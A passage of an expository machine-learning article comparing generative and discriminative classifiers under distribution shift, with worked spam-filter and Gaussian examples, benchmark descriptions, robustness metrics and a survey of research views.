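# Generative and discriminative classifiers under distribution shift

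## Two ways to build a classifier, and what distribution shift does to them

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as an email to spam or legitimate mail, or a patch of tissue to tumour or healthy. Developers usually build one by fitting a statistical model to training data, which are inputs paired with their correct labels. They then usually measure its accuracy on fresh data from the same source, where modern classifiers do very well. Accuracy often falls, sometimes steeply, when the data come from somewhere else, such as a hospital or a country that contributed nothing to the training data. Such a change in the data is called distribution shift. Researchers have long distinguished two ways to build a classifier, discriminative and generative. They disagree about whether the choice much affects how well a classifier withstands a shift, and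 even about how fundamental the difference is.

Write x for the input and y for the label. A discriminative classifier estimates p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, and contains no model of the inputs themselves. A generative classifier estimates p(x|y), the distribution of inputs within each class (the class-conditional density), along with p(y), how common each class is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of the label:

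p(y|x) = p(x|y) · p(y) / p(x)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of the label given the input, and p(y) is the prior. The denominator p(x) is the same for every class, so picking a label only requires finding the class with the largest product p(x|y) · p(y) (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*).

### One word, two spam filters

Suppose a company has 1,000 labelled emails, 400 of them spam, and builds a filter that checks only whether a message contains the word "winner". The word occurs in 120 of the 400 spam messages and in 12 of the 600 legitimate ones.

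The generative approach starts with how common each class is and how often a word appears in it. The prior for spam is 0.4, and the word "winner" appears in 30% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail. For a new message containing "winner", multiplying the prior by the word's frequency gives 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12 for spam and 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012 for legitimate mail. Dividing 0.12 by the sum of the two gives a posterior of 0.91 for spam.

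The discriminative approach estimates the probability of spam directly from whether a message contains the word. Of the 132 messages that contain it, 120 are spam, which again gives 0.91. Of the 868 that don't, 280 are spam, or 0.32. Logistic regression, the standard discriminative method for a problem this simple, would represent these probabilities with a bias of −0.74 and a weight of 3.04. The bias is the log-odds of spam without the word, and adding the weight gives the log-odds with it, 2.30.

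The two filters agree exactly because a single yes-or-no feature leaves no room for a wrong assumption about p(x|y). But the generative filter has three numbers and the logistic filter has only two, because the logistic filter lacks p(x), which is how often "winner" appears in mail.

With more features, the two classifiers can give different answers. Suppose the words "winner" and "prize" always appear together. Naive Bayes, the textbook generative classifier, treats features as independent within each class, so it multiplies in the 30% and the 2% twice. The posterior for spam rises to 0.99, although the second word adds no evidence. Logistic regression would divide the weight between the two words and stay at 0.91. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Logistic Regression*, give this double counting as a main reason to prefer the discriminative method on larger datasets. Bishop and Lasserre (2007),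 in *Generative or Discriminative?*, argue more generally that if the assumed form of the generative model were exactly right, the extra freedom of discriminative training could only hurt, so any gain from it must come from a mismatch between the model and the world. The generative model has the compensating advantage that it can also use unlabelled inputs.

The textbook argument for generative classifiers is that discriminative ones can ignore features they don't need to separate the classes. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a set of photographs in which all the dogs wear collars and none of the cats do. A model of p(y|x) can separate the classes perfectly using collars alone, while a model of p(x|y) also has to account for the rest of the animal.

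### What "generative" means here

In the older sense that Bishop and Lasserre give, a model is generative if it describes the joint distribution of inputs and labels, so that one could sample synthetic inputs from it. The word "generative" now calls to mind chatbots and image generators, but a language model can be a discriminative classifier in the older sense. A language model that receives an email with the question "is this spam?" and writes "yes" is discriminative in this use, even though it produces text, because it computes p(y|x), the probability of the answer given the email.

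To use a language model as a generative classifier, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, put a class marker in front of each training text and trained the model to predict the words that follow. To classify a new text, they computed the probability of the whole text under each class marker and chose the class that gave the highest. For images they used a diffusion classifier, which adds noise to the picture, predicts that noise under each class in turn, and picks the class with the smallest error. Both procedures need at least one run of the network per class, and Li and colleagues say they currently take an impractical amount of computation, especially the diffusion version.

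Generative classifiers are older than discriminative ones. Li and colleagues trace them to Ronald Fisher's 1936 work. The best-known method to come from that work, linear discriminant analysis, is generative despite its name. Discriminative neural networks have dominated since AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012.

### Kinds of shift

The broadest definition of distribution shift is simply that the training and test distributions differ, as Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, state it. Finer distinctions come from the two ways of factoring a joint distribution:

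p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y)

In covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. For example, a firm might train a spam filter on its sales staff's email and then use it for its engineers, who receive longer and more technical messages. The mix of messages changes, but whether a given message counts as spam does not depend on the department.

In label shift, p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same. If the spam filter from the "winner" example moves to a server where spam makes up 10% of the mail instead of 40%, and spammers write exactly as before, the correct posterior probability that a message containing "winner" is spam falls from 0.91 to 0.63.

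In subpopulation shift, every group in the test data also occurs in training, but the groups' proportions differ. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, write the training distribution as a weighted mixture of groups, Σ q_d P_d, where P_d is the distribution within group d and q_d is its share. Their satellite images contain far fewer examples from Africa than from the Americas. One classifier reached 55.3% accuracy on the Americas and 32.8% on Africa, so it works much worse for a user who cares mainly about African images than its overall accuracy suggests.

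Terminology for these shifts varies. When the test groups are absent from training, Koh and colleagues call the problem domain generalization, while many others call it domain shift. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) uses "subpopulation shift" for a change in p(y), which is label shift in the terms used here. Real shifts also rarely involve only one kind of change. Between one wildlife camera and the next, for instance, the lighting, the vegetation and the relative numbers of each species all differ.

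Nearly all of the experiments also rely on a distinction between core and spurious features. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* splits the input into core features, whose distribution given the label is the same in training and test, and spurious features, whose distribution given the label changes. If the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, the shape of the bill is a core feature. A lake in the background is a spurious feature, because its correlation with waterbirds depends on where the birds are photographed. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature.

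### The test sets

Five of the usual benchmarks come with their own training data, and Li and colleagues compare generative and discriminative classifiers on all five.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created the artificial Waterbirds dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues also use CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, where the task is to classify hair as blond or dark. The spurious feature is gender, and 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

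The other three datasets are part of WILDS. Camelyon17 contains small patches of lymph-node slides, and the classifier must detect tumour tissue in patches from a hospital outside the training set. Earlier work on similar data suggests that hospitals differ mostly in how they stain the slides. In FMoW, the classifier must identify the use of a building or piece of land from a satellite image, choosing from 62 categories. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later. The score is the accuracy on the worst of five world regions, so the test combines a shift over time with a subpopulation shift. CivilComments is the only text dataset of the five. The classifier must decide whether an online comment is toxic, and the risk is that it treats the mere mention of a group, such as Muslims or women, as a sign of toxicity.

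The remaining five sets are for testing only. Researchers run them on classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

ImageNetV2 is the mildest of these distribution shifts. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) gathered 10,000 new photographs by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could, and accuracy still dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points. It is unclear how much of this drop is a failure of the classifiers. Recht and colleagues recovered the old accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest images. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) cite an analysis that corrects for bias in how the images were selected and finds a drop of 3.6%.

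ImageNet-R, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced, contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. A ResNet-50, a widely used discriminative image network, misclassifies 7.9% of ordinary photographs of those classes and 63.9% of the ImageNet-R images. ImageNet-R includes drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, a dataset of black-and-white drawings, so good results on both are not independent evidence.

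ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs, also from 200 classes. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes how its compilers downloaded candidate images and discarded every one that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. That network therefore scores close to zero by construction, so comparing it with any other classifier on ImageNet-A is unfair. ObjectNet controls how objects are photographed instead of selecting images that a classifier gets wrong. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), crowd workers supplied photographs with prescribed backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. ObjectNet shares 113 classes with ImageNet.

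### Measuring robustness

Average accuracy can hide a shortcut completely, because the examples on which the shortcut fails are rare. Worst-group accuracy brings it out. One divides the test data by label and spurious feature, measures accuracy in each group, and reports the lowest figure. Here are two invented classifiers on data like Waterbirds:

| Group | Share of training data | Classifier A | Classifier B |
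|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73% | 99% | 94% |
| Waterbird on water | 22% | 98% | 93% |
| Landbird on water | 4% | 80% | 92% |
| Waterbird on land | 1% | 55% | 90% |
| Weighted average | | 97.6% | 93.7% |
| Worst group | | 55% | 90% |

A scores four points higher on average but does little better than chance on waterbirds on land. These figures are invented, but they are close to real ones. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in the standard way and got 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst group. The network had classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but it generalized poorly from those few examples to new ones.

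Published worst-group accuracies need careful interpretation. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) selects training settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires knowing the spurious feature in advance. Li and colleagues do not use that knowledge and tune on in-distribution accuracy alone, which is a harder test. The measure also relies on each group having the same composition at test time as in training. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* changes the mix of species within the smallest Waterbirds group, most existing methods lose worst-group accuracy.

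Effective robustness deals with a different problem, which is that better classifiers tend to be better everywhere. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 ImageNet models and found that accuracy on the ordinary test set predicts accuracy under shift very closely. They therefore fit a baseline β to standard models and credit a classifier f only with what exceeds it:

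ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test set and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one. For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues found the baseline to be roughly 1.11 × acc₁ − 20.2, in percentage points. Suppose a classifier scores 76% on ImageNet and 67% on ImageNetV2. The baseline predicts 64.2% on ImageNetV2, so the classifier's effective robustness is 2.8 points. Suppose a second classifier scores 82% on ImageNet and 70% on ImageNetV2. It is more accurate under shift than the first, but its effective robustness is −0.8 points because the baseline predicts 70.8%. An advantage of 2.8 points would be large, because the outliers that Taori and colleagues single out among the more accurate models lie between one and two points above the baseline.

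A classifier with a high ρ may not be useful, since ρ can rise while both accuracies fall. Taori and colleagues found this with networks trained to resist small malicious changes to the image. On one set of video frames, these networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate under the shift than the same network without the special training. The baseline also depends on the test set and on the models used to fit it. On ImageNet-A, no single line fits, because accuracy stays near chance up to the level of the ResNet-50 used to filter the images and then climbs sharply. The standard models that define the baseline are discriminative, so a generative classifier with positive effective robustness is more accurate under the shift than the trend for discriminative models predicts.

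### Three views

On one view, a trained discriminative classifier already embodies a generative model, because its outputs match the posterior of some joint distribution over inputs and labels, even though nobody fitted that distribution. Li and colleagues argue instead that discriminative training gives only boundaries between classes, based on whatever features separate the training data, so a classifier should model the whole input if it is to survive a shift. On a third view, the choice of objective matters less than the data and other training choices. Evidence for this comes from experiments by Taori and colleagues, in which more diverse training data was the only intervention that improved robustness to several natural shifts.

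## The view that a discriminative classifier computes the posterior of an implicit generative model

Logistic regression models only p(y|x), but its output has the same form as the posterior that Bayes' rule gives for several simple generative models. When a classifier's output has such a form, the corresponding joint distribution p(x, y) is called its implicit generative model. Proponents of this view extend it to deep networks, and they have some evidence that ordinary training produces networks with the structure it requires. The main difficulty is that many joint distributions share the same posterior, so it is unclear in what sense a trained classifier contains any particular one.

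### From two Gaussians to a logistic curve

Suppose the inputs of class 0 and class 1 follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with means μ₀ and μ₁. Both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how far and in which directions the inputs spread. Write π₀ and π₁ for the priors. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of class 1 are

log [p(y=1|x) / p(y=0|x)] = log(π₁/π₀) − ½(x − μ₁)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ₁) + ½(x − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ₀)

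The normalising constants of the two Gaussians have already cancelled, because they depend only on Σ. Multiplying out the brackets gives −½xᵀΣ⁻¹x from class 1 and +½xᵀΣ⁻¹x from class 0, and these cancel too. What remains is linear in x:

log-odds = wᵀx + b

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

b = ½μ₀ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₀ − ½μ₁ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₁ + log(π₁/π₀)

The posterior is then σ(wᵀx + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the logistic function. That is the formula for logistic regression.

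With a single input feature, means of −1 for class 0 and +1 for class 1, a variance of 1 and equal priors, w = 2 and b = 0. The posterior for class 1 is then σ(2x), which is 0.88 at x = 1. Bayes' rule gives the same value, because the density at x = 1 is 0.399 under class 1 and 0.054 under class 0, and 0.399 / (0.399 + 0.054) = 0.88.

The cancellation doesn't need bell curves. It works for any exponential family, meaning any set of distributions of the form

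p(x|y=k) = h(x) · exp(η_kᵀT(x) − A(η_k))

Here T(x) is a fixed list of quantities computed from the input, η_k holds the parameters of class k, and A makes the probabilities sum to one. The factor h(x) is the same for both classes and cancels, so the log-odds are (η₁ − η₀)ᵀT(x) plus a constant. Poisson distributions for counts have this form, and so do distributions of yes-or-no features, such as the presence of the word "winner" in the spam filter. The filter's weight of 3.04 is the log-odds of the word in spam, −0.85, minus its log-odds in legitimate mail, −3.89. Gaussian classes with different spreads also have this form, but their squared terms no longer cancel, so the log-odds are linear in x and x² together and the boundary between the classes can curve.

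### The last layer as a Gaussian classifier

The final layer of a classification network, the softmax layer, is logistic regression for more than two classes. It takes a vector of features f(x) from the layers below, computes a score, or logit, w_cᵀf(x) + b_c for each class c, and turns the logits into probabilities. The features could be Gaussian within each class even though the raw pixels of photographs are far from Gaussian. If the features in each class c have a Gaussian distribution with mean μ_c and a covariance Σ shared by all classes, Bayes' rule gives a softmax posterior with weights w_c = Σ⁻¹μ_c.

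Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on networks that had already been trained in the usual way. They ignored the softmax layer and computed the mean feature vector of each class, plus one shared covariance, from the training images. They then assigned each test image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance,

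(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀΣ⁻¹(f(x) − μ_c)

which is distance measured relative to the spread of the features. With a 34-layer ResNet, this classifier was as accurate as the original softmax on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs, and on SVHN, a collection of house-number digits. Generative classifiers trained from scratch usually do much worse than discriminative ones, so the match is notable.

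Adding new classes is a harder test. If each class is a Gaussian cluster, one can add a class by averaging the features of its images, without retraining the network. Lee and colleagues trained on half of CIFAR-100's classes and then added the other half. They scored each method by the area under the curve of accuracy on old classes plotted against accuracy on new ones. The Gaussian classifier scored 40.0%, against 32.7% for a softmax layer retrained as new classes arrived. When they added 100 ImageNet classes to all of CIFAR-100, the scores were 22.1% and 15.6%. None of these scores is high, but the Gaussian classifier did better in both experiments, as the Gaussian reading predicts.

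Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, offer a reason why such a simple classifier works so well. They trained 480 networks, covering three architectures and seven image datasets, and continued training long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. During this phase, the features of each class contracted towards their class mean. The class means, measured from their common centre, approached equal lengths and the widest equal angles possible, about 96 degrees apart for ten classes. The softmax weights lined up with the class means, and the network's decision came to match the rule of picking the class with the nearest mean.

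Papyan and colleagues call this end state neural collapse. The nearest-mean rule is Bayes' rule for Gaussian classes with equal priors and the same spherical covariance, so the end state is a simple generative classifier in feature space. For fixed features and a squared-error loss, the best last layer is a slightly modified version of linear discriminant analysis. Papyan and colleagues prove that this layer follows the nearest-mean rule if the features have collapsed and the means are evenly spread. They prove the same for the layer that training with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, tends toward on fixed features.

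But complete collapse is a problem for the view that the features carry a model of the input. A Gaussian with zero spread is a single point. If every picture of a waterbird had the same features, whether the bird was swimming or standing in a forest, those features could not describe how the pictures vary.

In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) found that the features of training images collapsed in many of their experiments, but the features of test images kept a substantial spread in all of them. This is compatible with the nearest-mean rule, which Papyan and colleagues checked on test images, because features can scatter around a class mean and still lie closer to it than to any other.

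Hui and colleagues also trained a network to separate four kinds of animal from four kinds of vehicle, using only the labels "animal" and "object", and then retrained it to tell all eight apart. The more the training features had collapsed in the first stage, the less accurate the network was in the second. Papyan and colleagues are more positive about the late phase of training and report a median gain of 0.35 percentage points in test accuracy, although two of their three networks lost accuracy on ImageNet. The Gaussian reading of the last layer therefore describes well how networks decide, but a network can fit that description while discarding much of what a generative model would need.

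### Rendering models and energies

Ankit Patel, Tan Nguyen and Richard Baraniuk tried to extend the generative reading to the rest of the network. Their deep rendering model describes how an image might come about. It starts from a class and adds detail in stages, using hidden variables to settle where each template goes and whether it appears at all. Classifying an image then means searching for the hidden variables that best account for it. The steps of that search match the operations of a convolutional network, the standard type of image network for most of the 2010s:

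- Comparing a template with the image at every position is a convolution.
- Keeping the best position is max-pooling, which passes on the largest response in a neighbourhood.
- Settling whether a template with match score s is present means taking the larger of s and 0. This is the rectified linear unit, the usual nonlinearity between layers.

A convolutional network's computation has the same form as inference in a rendering model, and the network could carry out that inference if its weights were the right templates. But ordinary training adjusts the weights only to predict labels, so they need not be templates that could be used to render an image.

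Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, take a route that works for any architecture. An energy-based model gives every input a number, its energy, and makes the probability of the input proportional to exp(−energy). Grathwohl and colleagues read the logit f(x)[y] as the negative energy of the pair (x, y):

p(x, y) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Z

Z is the constant that makes all the probabilities sum to one. Summing over the classes gives a density for the input alone:

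p(x) = Σ_y exp(f(x)[y]) / Z

Dividing the first expression by the second cancels Z and gives p(y|x) as the ordinary softmax. If Z is finite, any softmax classifier can therefore be read as a joint distribution without changing its weights.

The classifier's posterior does not determine p(x). Adding any function c(x) to all the logits of an input leaves the softmax output unchanged, because the extra factor cancels, but it multiplies p(x) by exp(c(x)). Label prediction alone therefore gives no basis for choosing c(x). In the one-feature example, the logits x and −x give the posterior σ(2x). The corresponding p(x) is proportional to eˣ + e⁻ˣ, which grows without limit in both directions, so no finite Z exists and p(x) is not a distribution. Subtracting x²/2 from both logits gives back the original pair of Gaussians, with the same posterior.

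Grathwohl and colleagues use this freedom to train p(x) as well. Their method, JEM, maximises log p(y|x) + log p(x). Maximising the second term raises the density at the training images and lowers it at images sampled from the model. JEM reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.8% for a standard network of the same type. Most of that gap came from removing batch normalisation, a common training aid. Removing it from the standard network raised its error from 4.2% to 6.4%. When they trained on p(x|y) instead, accuracy fell to 30.1%.

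JEM can also generate images, and Grathwohl and colleagues report that it is more robust. These results show that a classifier architecture can represent a usable generative model when trained to do so, but they are not evidence that a network trained only to predict labels represents one.

### Evidence from networks trained only on answers

In *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback*, Orhan and Ma (2016) looked for such evidence in small networks on nine perceptual tasks, such as searching for a target among distractors and deciding whether two signals had a common cause. The inputs came from simulated sensory neurons that fired randomly, and the reliability of the signal varied from trial to trial. After each trial, the network received the true value or the correct class, but no probabilities.

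The simplest task is cue combination, in which two groups of neurons carry noisy information about the same quantity s. With a flat prior, the best estimate is approximately

ŝ = φᵀ(r₁ + r₂) / 1ᵀ(r₁ + r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the spike counts of the two groups and φ lists the value to which each neuron responds most. The formula is an average of those values, weighted by spikes. If the first group fires 5 spikes centred on 10 and the second fires 25 spikes centred on 16, the estimate is (50 + 400) / 30 = 15. The more reliable group has more influence because it fires more.

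The trained networks came close to the optimum on all the tasks. They far outperformed reference models that treated every cue as equally reliable on the tasks where reliability matters. In one test, Orhan and Ma trained a cue-combination network on only 50 examples, all with the two groups equally reliable. They then tested it with one group's signal up to five times as strong as the other's. Its error was only 10.9% above the optimum, and it shifted its weight towards the more reliable group, as Bayes' rule requires.

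They also tested whether the networks represented uncertainty as well as the best estimate. They froze the hidden layer of a two-cue network and connected it to a new network that received a third cue. To weigh the third cue properly, the new network needed information about the reliability of the first two, which it could get only from the frozen layer. It performed nearly optimally, so the hidden layer had preserved that information even though the original task required only an estimate.

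This is good evidence that training on answers can produce posteriors, at least for simple artificial stimuli. For the tasks with class labels, theory already implies that the outputs approach the posterior given enough data and a large enough network, so the new finding is that small networks reach it quickly. The evidence for a generative model inside the network is weaker. Orhan and Ma attribute the success on untrained combinations partly to the target function, which in cue combination does not change when both spike counts grow by the same factor, and the rest to the network's inductive bias, its tendency to extend what it has learned in one way and not another.

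If the number of distractors in the search task changes, the network has to be retrained from scratch, while people adapt without effort. A system with a separate prior and likelihood could replace the part that had changed. These networks have no such part because they map inputs straight to answers, an approach known as amortised inference.

*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul et al., 2024) makes the more ambitious claim that a classifier can recover the hidden causes of its inputs. It assumes that each input x comes from a hidden unit vector z, whose coordinates represent things like size or position. Each class has a direction v_c, and the vectors z in that class cluster around it with density proportional to exp(κv_cᵀz), where κ sets how tight the clusters are. This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a round Gaussian on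 the surface of a sphere. A continuous function g maps z to x and never maps two different values of z to the same x. Under these assumptions, a network that reaches the global minimum of the cross-entropy loss has features f(x) that are a linear function of z.

The reasoning is close to the Gaussian derivation. If the classes are equally common, the true log-odds between classes c and a are κ(v_c − v_a)ᵀz. A network at the global minimum must reproduce them exactly, so

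β(w_c − w_a)ᵀf(x) = κ(v_c − v_a)ᵀz

for every pair of classes, where β is a scale factor that the network learns. If the class directions differ in enough ways, these equations leave only one possible f(x) for each z, and it is linear in z.

In simulations with 100 classes and five hidden dimensions, a linear map from the features explained 99.8% of the variance in z. This fell to 97.2% with ten dimensions and 82.1% with twenty. With five dimensions but much tighter clusters (κ = 50 instead of 10), it was 65.5%. Replacing the assumed cluster distribution with a Gaussian made little difference (99.6%), but replacing it with a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, lowered the figure to 85.4%.

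Reizinger and colleagues then trained networks to recognise object categories in benchmark datasets with known underlying factors, and tried to predict the other factors from the features with a linear map. For object size in the Shapes 3D dataset, the correlation between true and predicted values was 0.99 from a ResNet-18's features and 0.21 from raw pixels. On harder images from the MPI 3D real dataset, the correlation for one position coordinate was 0.71 from features and 0.44 from pixels. For networks trained on ImageNet, they tested factors that human annotators had marked, such as whether an object was unusually dark. Most of these could be predicted better than chance, though a few, including brightness, could also be predicted from an untrained network's features.

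The theorem covers less of the input than its title suggests. Identifying d hidden coordinates requires the differences between class directions to span d dimensions, which takes at least d + 1 classes. With two classes, as in Waterbirds, CelebA, Camelyon17 and CivilComments, the guarantee covers only one coordinate. However many classes there are, it excludes any coordinate with the same distribution in every class, such as lighting unrelated to the label. The theorem guarantees only the information on which the posterior depends, but a model of p(x|y) also needs the rest of the information in the input.

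In the Shapes 3D experiments, the network's features preserved size even though it varies independently of category, a result that goes beyond what the theorem establishes. Orhan and Ma mention a possible reason: even random projections of an input tend to preserve much of its information. If so, decoding a factor from the features shows that they retain information about it, but not that training built a model of it.

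### One posterior, many joint distributions

The strongest objection to this view is that a classifier's posterior p(y|x) is consistent with any distribution q(x) over inputs. For every q(x), the product q(x) · p(y|x) is a valid joint distribution whose posterior is p(y|x).

In the σ(2x) example, very different generative models give the same posterior. Two Gaussians at −2 and +2, each with variance 2, also give w = 4/2 = 2 and b = 0, as does any pair at −m and +m, each with variance m. A model that draws inputs uniformly between −3 and 3 and labels each one positive with probability σ(2x) has the same posterior too.

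| Joint distribution | p(x) at x = 0 | p(x) at x = 3 | p(y=1\|x) at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussians at ±1, variance 1 | 0.242 | 0.027 | 0.998 |
| Gaussians at ±2, variance 2 | 0.104 | 0.110 | 0.998 |
| Inputs uniform from −3 to 3 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.998 |

An input near 3 is about one-ninth as common as one near 0 under the first joint distribution, but slightly more common under the second. The posterior does not determine the class prior either. If the inputs are uniform from 0 to 3, the posterior is still σ(2x), but class 1 now makes up 88% of the data.

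Any classifier that outputs probabilities, even a very bad one, computes the posterior of some generative model, so this fact alone explains nothing about how the classifier behaves. The view is informative only when it comes with a particular generative model and a reason to prefer that model to the others, as Lee and colleagues provide for Gaussian features and Reizinger and colleagues provide for clusters on a sphere.

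In 2005 Tom Minka raised a related objection, about what happens when someone takes a generative model and tunes its parameters to predict labels. Practitioners call this discriminative training. Minka's view, which Bishop and Lasserre set out in detail, is that any given model has only one correct likelihood, so changing what one maximises amounts to changing the model. The new model is

q(x, y | θ, θ̃) = p(y|x, θ) · p(x|θ̃)

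The implicit generative model has two copies of the original generative model's parameters, θ for the labels and θ̃ for the inputs. If the prior over parameters treats the copies as independent, fitting θ is the same as discriminative training, and the distribution of the inputs does not affect it. If the prior forces the copies to be equal, the model reduces to the original one.

This is awkward for the implicit-model view. In the running example, θ might describe Gaussians at ±2 with variance 2 while θ̃ describes Gaussians at ±1 with variance 1. The labels and inputs would both come out right, but a generative model read off θ would give the wrong distribution of inputs, because θ is used only to predict labels from inputs.

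The two-copy model also allows hybrids between the generative and discriminative models. In the hybrids that Lasserre, Bishop and Minka developed, the prior pulls the copies together without making them equal, through a penalty proportional to ‖θ − θ̃‖²/σ², where σ is now a width, not the logistic function. The hybrid approaches the generative model as σ shrinks and the discriminative model as σ grows.

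Bishop and Lasserre tried this on two elongated clusters of 200 points each, with only two labelled points per cluster and a model that wrongly assumed round clusters. The purely generative fit put the decision boundary at right angles to the correct one because it fitted round clusters to the elongated groups of unlabelled points. The purely discriminative fit made no use of those points. An intermediate setting classified best, both here and in a task with eight kinds of object, where 40 of the 400 training images had labels. Both experiments had very few labels, which favours using the unlabelled inputs, and the hybrid doubles the number of parameters. Still, the results suggest that a classifier can be tied more or less closely to a model of its inputs.

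Defenders of the implicit model can reply that training favors some of the possibilities over others. Papyan and colleagues argue that the inductive bias of deep networks is much stronger than earlier theory implied. Training arrives at a tiny, highly symmetric subset of the last layers that would separate the training data with the widest margin. Reizinger and colleagues cite a proof by Roeder, Metz and Kingma that different networks trained with a discriminative objective converge to the same features, up to a linear map. If training reliably leads to one solution, perhaps it also singles out one generative model.

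This reply addresses only part of the problem. Many functions fit the training labels but disagree on inputs unlike the training data, so it matters a great deal under distribution shift which one a network computes. Inductive bias helps determine that. But it cannot determine which row of the table is right, because all three rows correspond to the same function and could correspond to the same network with the same weights. Choosing between them takes information from outside the classifier. Lee and colleagues went back to the training images to estimate means and covariances for a model of the features, and Grathwohl and colleagues added a term for p(x) to the training objective to get a model of the inputs.

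Azeraf, Monfrini and Pieczynski (2022), in *Deriving discriminative classifiers from generative models*, question the distinction itself. In their view, "generative" describes how someone constructs a classifier and not the classifier that results. Their simplest case is naive Bayes with T features, which normally picks the class with the largest p(y) · ∏ p(x_t|y). Bayes' rule allows one to replace each p(x_t|y) by p(y|x_t) · p(x_t) / p(y). The factors p(x_t) are the same for every class, so they drop out, and the posterior is proportional to

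p(y)^(1−T) · ∏ p(y|x_t)

This version contains no distribution over inputs, so by the usual definition it is discriminative, yet it gives the same answers. In the spam filter with "winner" and "prize", each word alone gives a 0.909 probability of spam, and the prior probability of spam is 0.4. The formula gives 0.909² / 0.4 = 2.07 for spam and 0.091² / 0.6 = 0.014 for legitimate mail, which normalize to a posterior of 0.99 for spam. This is as overconfident as before because the formula still relies on the assumption that the two words are independent within each class.

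Azeraf and colleagues extend the result to hidden Markov chains, an older family of models for labelling sequences such as the words of a sentence. Language-processing researchers had largely stopped using them, partly because arbitrary features such as word endings are hard to handle in the generative construction. The rewritten form can use any classifier that estimates p(y|x_t) from whatever features are available.

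If Azeraf and colleagues are right, nothing about a finished classifier's map from inputs to probabilities makes it generative or discriminative. How the classifier is built still matters, because it affects which map results. For example, naive Bayes and logistic regression can represent the same spam filters, but fitting them to the same emails produces different ones.

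## The view that classifiers should model the whole input

The main argument for generative classifiers is that their training makes them less likely to rely on shortcuts. A discriminative classifier learns little more once it predicts the training labels confidently, and a shortcut can be enough for that on most of the data. A generative classifier models p(x|y), so it has to predict everything in the input, and most of that task remains after it has learned the shortcut. Li, Kumar and Pathak tested this argument on five benchmarks, and their generative classifiers were the most accurate under shift on all five. It is less clear how much of that advantage comes from modelling the input, because the classifiers they compared also differed in other ways.

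### How a shortcut uses up the training signal

In a hypothetical training set of 100 photographs, half show waterbirds and half show landbirds, and the background matches the bird in 95 of them. The bill always identifies the bird, but the background is easier to learn. The standard loss on one photograph is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. Training adjusts each weight in proportion to the gradient of the loss. If bill shape is coded as +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, each photograph pushes the weight on bill shape in the right direction by 1 − p. At the start, p is 0.5 for every photograph, so the total push is 50.

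Now suppose the network learns the background first. With nothing else to go on, it does best by giving p = 0.95 when the background matches and p = 0.05 when it doesn't. The total push towards the bill is then

95 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.95 = 9.5

That push is about a fifth of what it was, and half of it comes from five photographs. A large network can memorise five photographs by accidental details, such as an oddly shaped branch. After that the push nearly disappears, and the network may never have learned much about bills. Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50 is consistent with this, since it classified all 56 training images of waterbirds on land correctly but did poorly on new ones.

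A generative classifier's loss is −log p(x|y), which covers every pixel or word in the input. Learning that waterbirds usually appear over water helps the classifier predict the background but not the bill, so it keeps learning from its errors on the bill. Its gradient also never reaches zero, because it can always make a training example more probable.

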